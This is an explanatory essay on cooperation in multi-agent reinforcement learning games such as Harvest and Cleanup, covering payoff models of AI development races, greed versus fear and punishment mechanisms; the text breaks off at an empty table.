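# Cooperation mechanisms from multi-agent reinforcement learning and whether they carry over to AI development races

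## Harvest, Cleanup and the agents that learn to play them

In a social dilemma, each party gains by defecting, or putting its own interest first, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Overfishing is a familiar example. Social scientists have studied such dilemmas for decades, in theory, in the field and in laboratory experiments with volunteers. Since about 2017, computer scientists have also simulated them with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several software agents share an environment and each learns by trial and error to increase its own reward. Selfish agents trained this way usually ruin the resources they share. Researchers have found several mechanisms that prevent this by changing either the agents or the rules of the game.

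The findings may matter outside simulation because competition between AI developers looks similar. In a development race, companies or states compete to reach a more capable AI system first, and effort spent on safety slows them down. A developer might cut that effort to get ahead of careful rivals, or only because it expects its rivals to cut theirs. A mechanism from the simulations carries over if the conditions it needs also hold in the race. Finding those conditions means looking first at what the simulated agents face and how they learn.

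### Greed and fear

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) give in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years. Each suspect therefore serves one year less by testifying, whatever the other does. But if both follow this reasoning, each serves two years instead of the one they would have served by staying silent.

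In the Stag Hunt, cooperation can fail for another reason. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. If both hunt the stag, neither wants to switch, because a share of a stag is worth more than a hare. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so a hunter who doubts that the other will help will hunt a hare instead.

In both games, R is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P is what each gets when both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) counts a game as a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when players have a motive to defect from greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The condition 2R > T + S rules out games in which the players would do as well by taking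 turns exploiting each other. The paper's example payoffs for the two games, and for a third called Chicken, clearly distinguish greed from fear.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Greed and fear are differences between payoffs, not emotions, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, makes explicit. The distinction between greed and fear affects what it takes to get players to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, a player who becomes certain that the other will cooperate has no reason left to defect, so reassurance is enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player with the same certainty still gains by defecting, which is greed, so the payoffs have to change.

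*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes two broad types of dilemma with many players. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which each player is tempted by a private benefit that depletes a shared resource, as in a fishery. Cooperating means refraining from taking. Cleanup is a public-goods dilemma, in which someone must make a personal sacrifice to provide a resource that everyone then enjoys, as when farmers maintain a common irrigation channel. Here, cooperating means contributing.

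### Independent learners

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates or defects in a single move. Leibo and colleagues objected that real cooperation takes time, comes in degrees and happens while each side sees only part of what the other is doing. To capture this, they used Markov games, which have a set of possible states, such as every arrangement of agents and apples on a map. At each step, every agent observes part of the current state and chooses an action. The agents' combined actions and chance determine the next state and each agent's reward.

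An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action for anything the agent might observe. In a Markov game, cooperation is a property of policies, so whether picking an apple counts as cooperation or defection depends on the agent's pattern of actions over many steps.

Each agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

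where r₀, r₁ and so on are the agent's own rewards at successive steps, E stands for the average over chance events, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Leibo and colleagues set γ to 0.99. That looks patient, but a reward 100 steps away then counts for about 0.37 of its face value, and one 500 steps away for less than 0.01.

The agents are also independent learners. Each adjusts its policy using only its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. It does not reason about how the others learn or how they might respond if it behaved differently, which Leibo and colleagues call a form of bounded rationality. Because the others are learning too, each agent's environment keeps changing.

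Hughes and colleagues train their agents with an algorithm called A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). A neural network produces both a policy and a running estimate of how much reward to expect. When an action turns out better than the estimate, the algorithm makes that action more probable in similar circumstances. Many later studies use PPO (proximal policy optimization), which works on the same principle. Agents trained this way don't make promises or bargain, and their apparent strategies are closer to habits that have been rewarded over a great many repetitions.

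### The rules of Harvest and Cleanup

In Hughes and colleagues' version of both games, five agents move around a two-dimensional grid, and each sees a 15-by-15-square window around itself. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Agents can also fine each other with a beam. A hit lowers the firing agent's reward by 1 and the struck agent's by 50, and a miss has no penalty.

In Harvest, apples grow in an orchard that resets after each 1,000-step episode. At each step, an empty site regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares, counted along the rows and columns of the grid. The probability is 0 with no apples nearby, 0.005 with one, 0.02 with two, and 0.05 with three or more. Once agents strip an area completely, nothing grows there again until the next episode.

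The last few apples in a patch matter a lot, as a small example shows. Four apple sites form a square, far from all others, so that each site is within range of the other three. Agents always leave a fixed number of apples unpicked and pick any new one as soon as it appears.

| Apples left standing | Regrowth probability at each empty site | Expected new apples in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 50 |
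| 2 | 0.02 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving two apples instead of three reduces the yield by a fifth, and leaving one instead of two reduces what remains by more than half. An agent that eats the last apple at the start of an episode gains 1 apple and prevents an expected 15 more from growing.

Whether that loss deters the agent depends on how many others share it. Suppose three apples are standing and γ is 0.99. Future regrowth, at 0.05 apples a step, has a discounted value of roughly 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5 apples. A lone agent should therefore wait, since eating all three apples now brings only 3. If five agents split the regrowth equally, each share is worth 1, so an agent gains more by taking the three apples now. Trained agents behave consistently with this calculation, at least when alone. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*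 (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the orchard game, found that a single agent on a small map learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably.

Their original version had somewhat different regrowth rates, and its beam removed the target from play for 25 steps instead of fining it. Later studies have used both kinds of beam under the name Harvest. The choice of beam matters a good deal in studies of punishment.

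In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but waste in a river elsewhere on the map slows their growth, and enough waste stops it. At each step there is a 50% chance that new waste appears in the river, until waste covers 40% of it. Each episode starts with slightly more waste than it takes to stop growth, so no agent can eat until one of them cleans. Agents have a second beam that removes waste, but using it earns no reward. An agent at the river is also too far away to collect apples, which the others can eat in the meantime. Because waste keeps appearing, agents have to keep cleaning for apples to keep growing.

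### Schelling diagrams

A table of payoffs becomes unwieldy beyond two players, so researchers in this field use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis shows the number of other players who cooperate. One curve shows the payoff to a player who joins them, and another shows the payoff to a player who defects. Wherever the defection curve is higher, a player gains by defecting.

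Write C(k) and D(k) for the payoffs to a cooperator and a defector when k of the other players cooperate, and let N be the total number of players. In this notation, a Markov game with separate sets of cooperative and defecting policies is a sequential social dilemma, by the definition Hughes and colleagues use, under these conditions:

1. Everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: C(N − 1) > D(0).
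2. Cooperating among cooperators beats cooperating alone: C(N − 1) > C(0).
3. At least one motive to defect is present. Fear means that D(k) > C(k) when k is small, and greed means that D(k) > C(k) when k is large.

With two players these reduce to the inequalities for R, P, S and T, apart from the one about taking turns.

Nobody can calculate the curves for a game as complex as Harvest, so Hughes and colleagues measured them. In Harvest, they made some agents cooperate by blocking them from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they made some agents defect by removing their ability to clean, and encouraged the rest with a small group reward. Both games met the definition, and both are also what they call intertemporal dilemmas, where defecting is an agent's best choice over a short enough horizon, whatever the rest of the group does, but causes harm later.

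Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *SocialJax*, a faster implementation of these and other games, and found that the motive to defect is fear in Harvest and greed in Cleanup. In their open-orchard version of Harvest, an agent does better by holding back if all the others do, but one defector is enough to do severe harm because it typically eats the last apple in a patch. In their version of Cleanup, apples don't grow at all until at least three agents are cleaning, and once enough agents are cleaning, another agent earns more by staying in the field.

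The four-site patch gives a rough idea of why Harvest comes out this way. Over a whole episode, without discounting, five restrained agents would share about 50 apples, or ten each, well above the three that one agent could grab at once. Greed appears in the patch only when agents heavily discount the future. Fear appears even without discounting, because an agent that holds back while the others strip the patch ends up with nothing.

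### What selfish learners do

An individual agent's reward is a poor guide to how the group is faring, so experimenters track several measures. Perolat and colleagues defined four.

- Collective return, which they also call efficiency, is the total reward of all agents over an episode, divided in their formula by the number of steps.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. For N agents with returns R₁ to R_N it equals 1 − (the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2N × the sum of all returns). If five agents earn the same, equality is 1; if one of them takes everything, it is 0.2.
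- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. Steady harvesting through a 1,000-step episode gives about 500, and an orchard stripped by step 200 cannot score above 200.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, as opposed to sitting out a time-out. It applies only where the beam removes its target.

For Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues added a measure, the number of waste squares cleaned. A high collective return can hide inequality between agents. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trained five Cleanup agents with an added reward for how well the others did. The group gathered 1,530 apples, but its poorest agent earned nothing for the entire run, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

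Without any such addition, selfish learners fail in both games. The plain A3C agents of Hughes and colleagues did not reach a good collective outcome in either. In the SocialJax experiments, Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents either on their individual rewards or on a single reward pooled across the group. In Cleanup, the average return was 0 with individual rewards and 970 with the pooled reward. In the open orchard, the averages were 67 and 420. Each comparison used the same game and type of learning algorithm, which suggests that the incentives caused the failure, rather than a lack of skill. The plain PPO agents of Mohamed and colleagues rarely cleaned even though they could see the whole Cleanup map, so limited sight does not explain the failure either. Skill can even make the outcome worse. In the original orchard game, the harvest collapsed once the agents became good at finding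 apples, and it recovered only after they learned to knock one another out of play.

Agents that can reason about the dilemma do better, to some extent, than agents that merely form habits. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put eight large language models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, into extended versions of both games. The models had no training in the games. They played in teams of five copies, could not communicate, and kept written notes over five trials in which they also had to discover some hidden rules. Every team exhausted the orchard before a trial was over. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive much longer than the others because it worked out that it should wait for regrowth, but its restraint faded after the second trial. One of its agents wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". In nearly every team, fewer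 and fewer agents cleaned the river.

Mixed teams of five different models showed the contrast between the games. Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of its teammates almost stopped, which kept the apples growing but greatly lowered its own score. In the orchard its restraint achieved nothing, and the mixed team stripped the trees about as fast as teams of less restrained models had. So a lone cooperator can sometimes sustain a public good if it accepts a much lower score, but it cannot protect a commons from four others who keep taking.

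Researchers have tried five main kinds of remedy. Sanctions let agents penalise one another for their conduct, for instance by firing the fining beam at an agent that overharvests. Reputation, which *Gossip Agents* (2026) studies in Harvest, lets agents treat one another according to what they have seen or heard of past behaviour. Two other remedies are intrinsic rewards, which are terms the designer adds to an agent's own reward. Inequity aversion penalises an agent for earning more or less than its peers, and social influence rewards an agent when its actions change what other agents do. Binding contracts let agents agree beforehand to transfer reward from one to another whenever someone acts in a way the contract specifies.

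## How the payoffs of a development race differ from those of a commons game

Hughes and colleagues could measure the payoffs in Harvest by running the game with some agents forced to cooperate. Nobody can do the same for a development race, so researchers build small mathematical models of the race, with payoffs they find plausible, and work out what rational developers would do. The models' results differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how much better it is to win than to lose and how bad a disaster would be for the developers themselves.

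### A model of cutting precautions

Later studies of AI races usually start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

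Each unit of safety therefore reduces a team's speed by one unit. Differences in capability mostly decide the race when µ is large, but cutting corners matters more when µ is small. A team that wins without a disaster gets 1, and a disaster gives every team 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

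Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Gain and loss balance when

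s = µ / (en),

or at total safety if µ is at least en. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning would then be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. These payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

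With µ = 2 and e = 1, the model gives these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises the risk. It can lower the risk only when teams know just their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

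The finding on information concerns only what teams know about capability, not whether they can check one another's precautions. Each team also chooses only once, so the information can affect how much risk it takes but can't help it respond to a rival's conduct.

A more recent model supports the finding about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) analyses firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace people in most intellectual work. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

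### When disaster is worse than losing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Several later researchers allow it to be worse and reach quite different conclusions. Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race between states for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They accept the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that the same assumption implies the race itself is extremely dangerous. The race would heighten the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, which has the structure of a Stag Hunt, rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

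Whether that is right depends on the numbers. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, give a simple condition. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A baseline country beats an accelerated one with probability x, which is below one half, and both countries pay a cost c if either accelerates. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

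(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and otherwise a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. If winning is worth 100 more than losing and x is 0.1, the dividing line is a cost of 40. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a game between the United States and China could create conditions for cooperation.

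Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a richer model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two states each choose to pause or race. A win by a state that pauses carries no risk of catastrophe (s = 1), while a win by a state that races carries a 15% risk (s = 0.85). One state can still win when both pause, but it does so with full precautions. If the winner avoids catastrophe, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. A catastrophe gives both states −C, where C can be greater than 1. The states' capabilities may differ by Δ, and σ controls how much luck affects who wins.

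Two thresholds follow. Write Q for the rival's chance of winning when both play the same strategy, and B for (1 − s)/σ, the advantage gained by racing. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × Q − 1,

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × Q − 1.

For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Reducing the winner's advantage W to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

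Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. If the gap is large enough for the leader to win 88% of the time when both move at the same speed, then for C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to exploit the pause. Both states fear catastrophe equally, but the laggard has less to lose by gambling.

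The model assumes that states choose once, act as single rational players and agree about C, and that the race ends when one of them succeeds. Roussel and colleagues also find that greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible favours a pause. But in their formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ instead measures how loosely capability determines the winner. They argue that a self-interested moratorium may be closer than people assume, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes since 2023. This is decent evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show how a government would weigh catastrophe against victory, which is what C measures.

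Companies can also have a selfish reason to slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that care only about profit. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and the firms risk disaster whenever the leader's capability is above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

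The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous racing is. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these cutoffs, permanent racing and a safe pace are both equilibria. The second cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone falls behind its rival as well as losing growth. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

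### A worked race game

A smaller game with fixed numbers makes these results easier to apply. Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each chooses either Careful, which means doing full safety work, or Fast, which means cutting safety work to gain speed. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one chooses Fast, that developer wins with probability 0.9. A Careful winner never causes a disaster, but a Fast winner causes one with probability 0.3, in which case the prize is destroyed and each developer loses a further L.

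- If both are Careful, each expects 50.
- If one is Fast, it wins safely with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and a disaster happens with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The Fast developer expects 63 − 0.27L and the Careful one 10 − 0.27L.
- If both are Fast, one of them wins safely with probability 0.7, and each expects 35 − 0.3L.

Greed, the gain from going Fast against a Careful rival, is (63 − 0.27L) − 50 = 13 − 0.27L. Fear, the gain from going Fast against a Fast rival, is (35 − 0.3L) − (10 − 0.27L) = 25 − 0.03L. Greed falls to zero when L reaches 13/0.27, or about 48, but fear does not fall to zero until L reaches 25/0.03, or about 833.

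| L | Both Careful | Fast against Careful | Careful against Fast | Both Fast | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 63 | 10 | 35 | 13 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 36 | −17 | 5 | −14 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 50 | −207 | −260 | −265 | −257 | −5 |

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below about 48 and a Stag Hunt from there to about 833. Above that, Careful is dominant (better whatever the other player does), so there is no dilemma.

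Cooperation isn't guaranteed in the Stag Hunt range. If a developer thinks its rival will be Careful with probability q, being Careful is worthwhile when q × (0.27L − 13) > (1 − q) × (25 − 0.03L). This requires q to be above about 0.98 at L = 50, 0.61 at L = 100 and 0.12 at L = 400. Just past the first threshold, a developer must be nearly certain that its rival will be Careful, so the game differs little in practice from a Prisoner's Dilemma.

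The thresholds also depend on the other numbers. If a Fast winner causes disaster with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, they rise to about 344 and 3,500. The upper threshold is especially sensitive to a lone Careful developer's chance of winning. It exists only because that developer still wins one time in ten, which reduces the risk of disaster from 30% to 27%. If the chance were one in a hundred, L would have to exceed 11,000 before Careful became dominant.

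*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a very similar game in which a lone racer always wins. Restraint by both sides is stable in that game once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% probability is enough. Fear remains unless doom is certain, because a developer that holds back while its rival races does nothing to reduce the danger. If both sides hold back in the post's game, nobody builds the system. Careful developers in the worked game still build it and share the prize in expectation, so they give up less by holding back. With a 30% risk and a prize of 100, the first threshold, the loss from doom above which mutual restraint is stable, is therefore 233 in the post's game and 48 in the worked game.

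### How a race differs from an orchard

The worked game partly resembles Harvest. One Fast developer raises the risk of disaster from zero to 27%, and a second adds only three percentage points, much as one greedy agent in Harvest can ruin an orchard that the others are protecting. As L rises, greed disappears first, leaving fear, which is the motive Guo and colleagues found in Harvest. But a race differs from both grid games in ways that could matter for the remedies.

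In Harvest, a defector takes more than its share of the apples and the others eat what is left. A race may have a prize that only one party can take, so being the only cooperator is much worse than in Harvest. The Careful developer's expected payoff falls from 50 to 10 even if L is zero. Its loss can also last if the winner can use the prize to keep others from catching up.

The harm from a development race also reaches people outside the game, whereas an orchard's collapse leaves only the agents that stripped it hungry. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI accidents could harm people who are neither customers nor developers, and that the losses could be too large for a company or its insurer to cover. Suppose a disaster in the worked game costs outsiders 10,000. A developer that goes Fast against a Careful rival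 then imposes an expected loss of 2,700 on them, while its own expected gain is 13 if L is zero. The outsiders' loss doesn't appear in the developer's payoff, because L counts only what the developer itself would lose. A company can't lose more than it is worth, but the people who run it could have a much higher L, since they would share in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Cooperation between developers doesn't always protect outsiders. The worked game assumes that speed has no value to the two developers jointly. If two Fast developers reached the prize sooner and this made it worth 150, each would expect 52.5 at L = 0, slightly more than the 50 from both being Careful, so both would prefer the race. The LessWrong post calls this kind of game Deadlock. In such a game, a mechanism that helps players reach the outcome they jointly prefer would not protect outsiders.

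An orchard resets after every episode, and the agents train through a great many of them. A development race may end with a single event. Abraham and colleagues examine this by letting countries invest round after round, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in a given round. When each country keeps to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < the interim return from restraint − the interim return from accelerating alone.

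With a winning margin of 100, x = 0.1 and c = 0, the bracket equals 40. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, a developer has to gain at least 4.4 more per round from restraint than from acceleration. If the chance is 50%, it has to gain at least 40 more. Everyday rewards for good conduct, such as customers' trust, therefore count for less as AGI gets closer. Developers also couldn't learn from a catastrophe, because there would be no second episode.

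Most race models have few players, which helps in some respects. Two or three developers can negotiate and monitor one another more easily than a large fishing fleet can. But the developers are also unequal, unlike five agents that start with identical abilities and rules. In the Subversion case, a leader's restraint can create an opening for a laggard, so a mechanism that works between equals may need different terms for each developer.

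Many mechanisms work only if the other parties can observe a breach and tell who committed it. An agent in Harvest can see a neighbour eat the last apple in a patch if this happens within its observation window. Safety work takes place mostly inside a company, and Askell and colleagues note that it comes in degrees, so there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh show that if rivals see a new model only after a lag, a firm that breaks a safe pace can build up a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before anyone responds. When the hazard is in the middle range and never rises to the upper cutoff, firms can sustain the safe pace only if the lag is short enough.

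Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Players in that model choose only once, and the knowledge helps them judge how much risk to take. When players can adjust their speed continually, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the knowledge also lets them respond if a rival speeds up, and expecting that response deters the rival from doing so. Since real developers adjust their plans all the time, Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide to monitoring. The earlier result is still a reason to be wary of announcing who is ahead when nothing commits the developers to restraint.

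Finally, developers may disagree about L. In Harvest, the regrowth rates are fixed and agents repeatedly experience the results of overharvesting. No developer has repeated experience of a catastrophe, so estimates of its probability and severity rest on argument. Suppose one developer has an L of 20 and the other an L of 200. Fast is dominant for the first. The second would prefer both to be Careful, but its best response to a Fast rival is to go Fast too. Their payoffs are then 29 and −25, when each could have had 50. If the second developer's L were 1,000, it would stay Careful while the other raced, and the risk of disaster would still be 27%. Making one developer more concerned may therefore achieve very little unless the other becomes more concerned too.

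### Races that are not winner-take-all

All of these difficulties are smaller if the loser keeps a good part of the gains. Suppose the worked game has a second prize, so that the winner gets a and the loser gets 100 − a unless a disaster destroys both. With L at zero, a lone Fast developer expects

0.63a + 0.1(100 − a) = 10 + 0.53a.

This is greater than 50 only if a is above about 75. If the winner gets less than that, greed disappears and the game is a Stag Hunt, even without an extra penalty for catastrophe. Fear also disappears once the winner's share falls below about 53. Whether a race is a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore depends heavily on how unequally the prize is split.

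The payoffs of a development race may not heavily favor the winner. Askell and colleagues observe that companies entering a market later can build on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They also note that AI development may have no end point. A perpetual race to stay ahead still puts pressure on safety, but it gives companies repeated chances to reward and punish one another.

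*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a similar case about states. It disputes the usual argument for racing, that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else. A small lead might not be enough, and a large one would be hard to keep because rivals could steal the model, train their own systems on its outputs, or sabotage the data centres. A period in which AI rapidly improves itself could widen the lead, as the paper acknowledges, but it would also raise the chance that nobody stays in control.

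They illustrate the argument with a table of payoffs. It starts as a Prisoner's Dilemma, with 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the added risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. Racing now has the same payoff as restraint if the rival holds back and a higher one if the rival races, so the table alone gives a cautious state little reason to hold back. Their case needs the further claim, which they raise but set aside, that a catastrophe might be substantially worse than a rival's dominance. It also relies on a state's restraint making its rival less likely to race.

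In 2025 they judged that no race to AGI was yet under way, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. By September 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of several leading American AI companies publicly favoured slowing frontier development. Their statements suggest that they feel some pressure to go faster than they would like, but don't show whether their companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. That depends on whether a company would still speed up if it were sure that its rivals had slowed down.

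### A test for mechanisms

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust that others will cooperate, a better outcome when everyone does, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a worse outcome when everyone defects. The first corresponds to q in the worked game, and the other four correspond to its payoffs. Any mechanism that gets self-interested developers to be Careful has to change at least one of these, or what the developers believe about it.

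At L = 0, a penalty of more than 13 for going Fast against a Careful rival removes greed and turns the game into a Stag Hunt. A penalty of more than 25 for going Fast, whatever the rival does, makes Careful dominant. Reassurance alone has no effect at L = 0, but at L = 100 it is enough if it raises q above 0.61.

Whether a mechanism carries over then depends on what conditions it needs to work and whether a development race meets them. Identifying those conditions means establishing which payoff or belief the mechanism changes and by how much, who has to operate it, what they must be able to observe, and whether it needs many repetitions to take effect. Whether a race meets them has to be assessed separately for companies and for states, because a court can impose a penalty on a company that nobody may be able to impose on a powerful state.

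## Punishing and excluding those who defect

Researchers have simulated three kinds of sanction. A fine lowers the target's reward. A temporary exclusion removes the target from the game, so it can't collect anything until it returns. A norm is a shared pattern of approval and disapproval that agents use to decide whom to punish, by whatever means they have.

Fines and exclusions both make defection less attractive. But exclusion also removes a competitor, so an agent may gain by excluding others whether or not they have defected. This happened in the first experiments with the orchard game.

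### Exclusion in the orchard

Perolat and colleagues put twelve selfish agents in an open orchard, each with a beam that removed any agent it hit from the orchard for 25 steps. A hit did not directly change the reward of either agent involved, but the target could not pick while it was gone, and the agent that fired lost the time it spent chasing and aiming.

Apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes. The agents began by moving at random and eating whatever apples they came across, which already brought in almost as many as the group would ever collect. They found no benefit in firing the beam and soon stopped. Meanwhile, they learned to head for the densest clusters of apples, and eventually became so good at it that the harvest collapsed. At the worst point, they stripped the orchard by about step 500 of each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they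 acted at random.

The harvest began to recover around episode 1,500. With apples scarce, agents learned that hitting a rival with the beam stopped it from taking apples they could eat. They gradually did this even when apples were more abundant. As the average number of agents in play fell, the orchard began to last through the whole episode, and the total harvest rose slightly above its original level. In a version without the beam, the agents' final behaviour was much less sustainable.

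So the orchard recovered because there were fewer pickers, and those still in play had no need to hold back. The agents fired at whoever was competing with them rather than enforcing a rule against overharvesting. Each hit removes one agent for only 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode, so keeping an average of three agents out of play takes 120 hits per episode.

Restraint did appear where an agent could defend a territory. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents, it took over a small part of the map and kept the apples there growing, while the others generally stripped the rest of the map. The agent with the beam earned more than the others. Since no other agent could take the apples it left, it gained by waiting for regrowth, as a lone agent would.

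Territories also made the agents less equal. Perolat and colleagues compared maps on which walls made regions easier or harder to defend, with all twelve agents able to fire. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but not if one was richer than the others. When regions had extra entrances or no walls, learning first brought no lasting advantage.

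Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam than by not using it, however many others used it, so in equilibrium every agent uses it. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not use it. Exclusion can rescue a commons and still be a social dilemma itself, because each agent gains from excluding others more than is good for the group.

### What a fine costs the punisher

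A fine doesn't remove its target, so a selfish agent has less reason to misuse fines, but also less reason to impose them at all. Deterring overharvesting benefits every agent, including those that never give up reward to punish, so each would rather leave the punishing to others. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem.

The problem is easier to overcome if punishers lose little reward relative to the players they punish, and researchers have chosen very different ratios. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021), agents and human volunteers played Cleanup, and punishers lost more reward than in Hughes and colleagues' games. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), agents played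 a berry-picking game in which punishers lost even more, but they earned a reward for punishing agents that had broken a rule.

| Study | Effect on the punisher | Effect on the target | Harm per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
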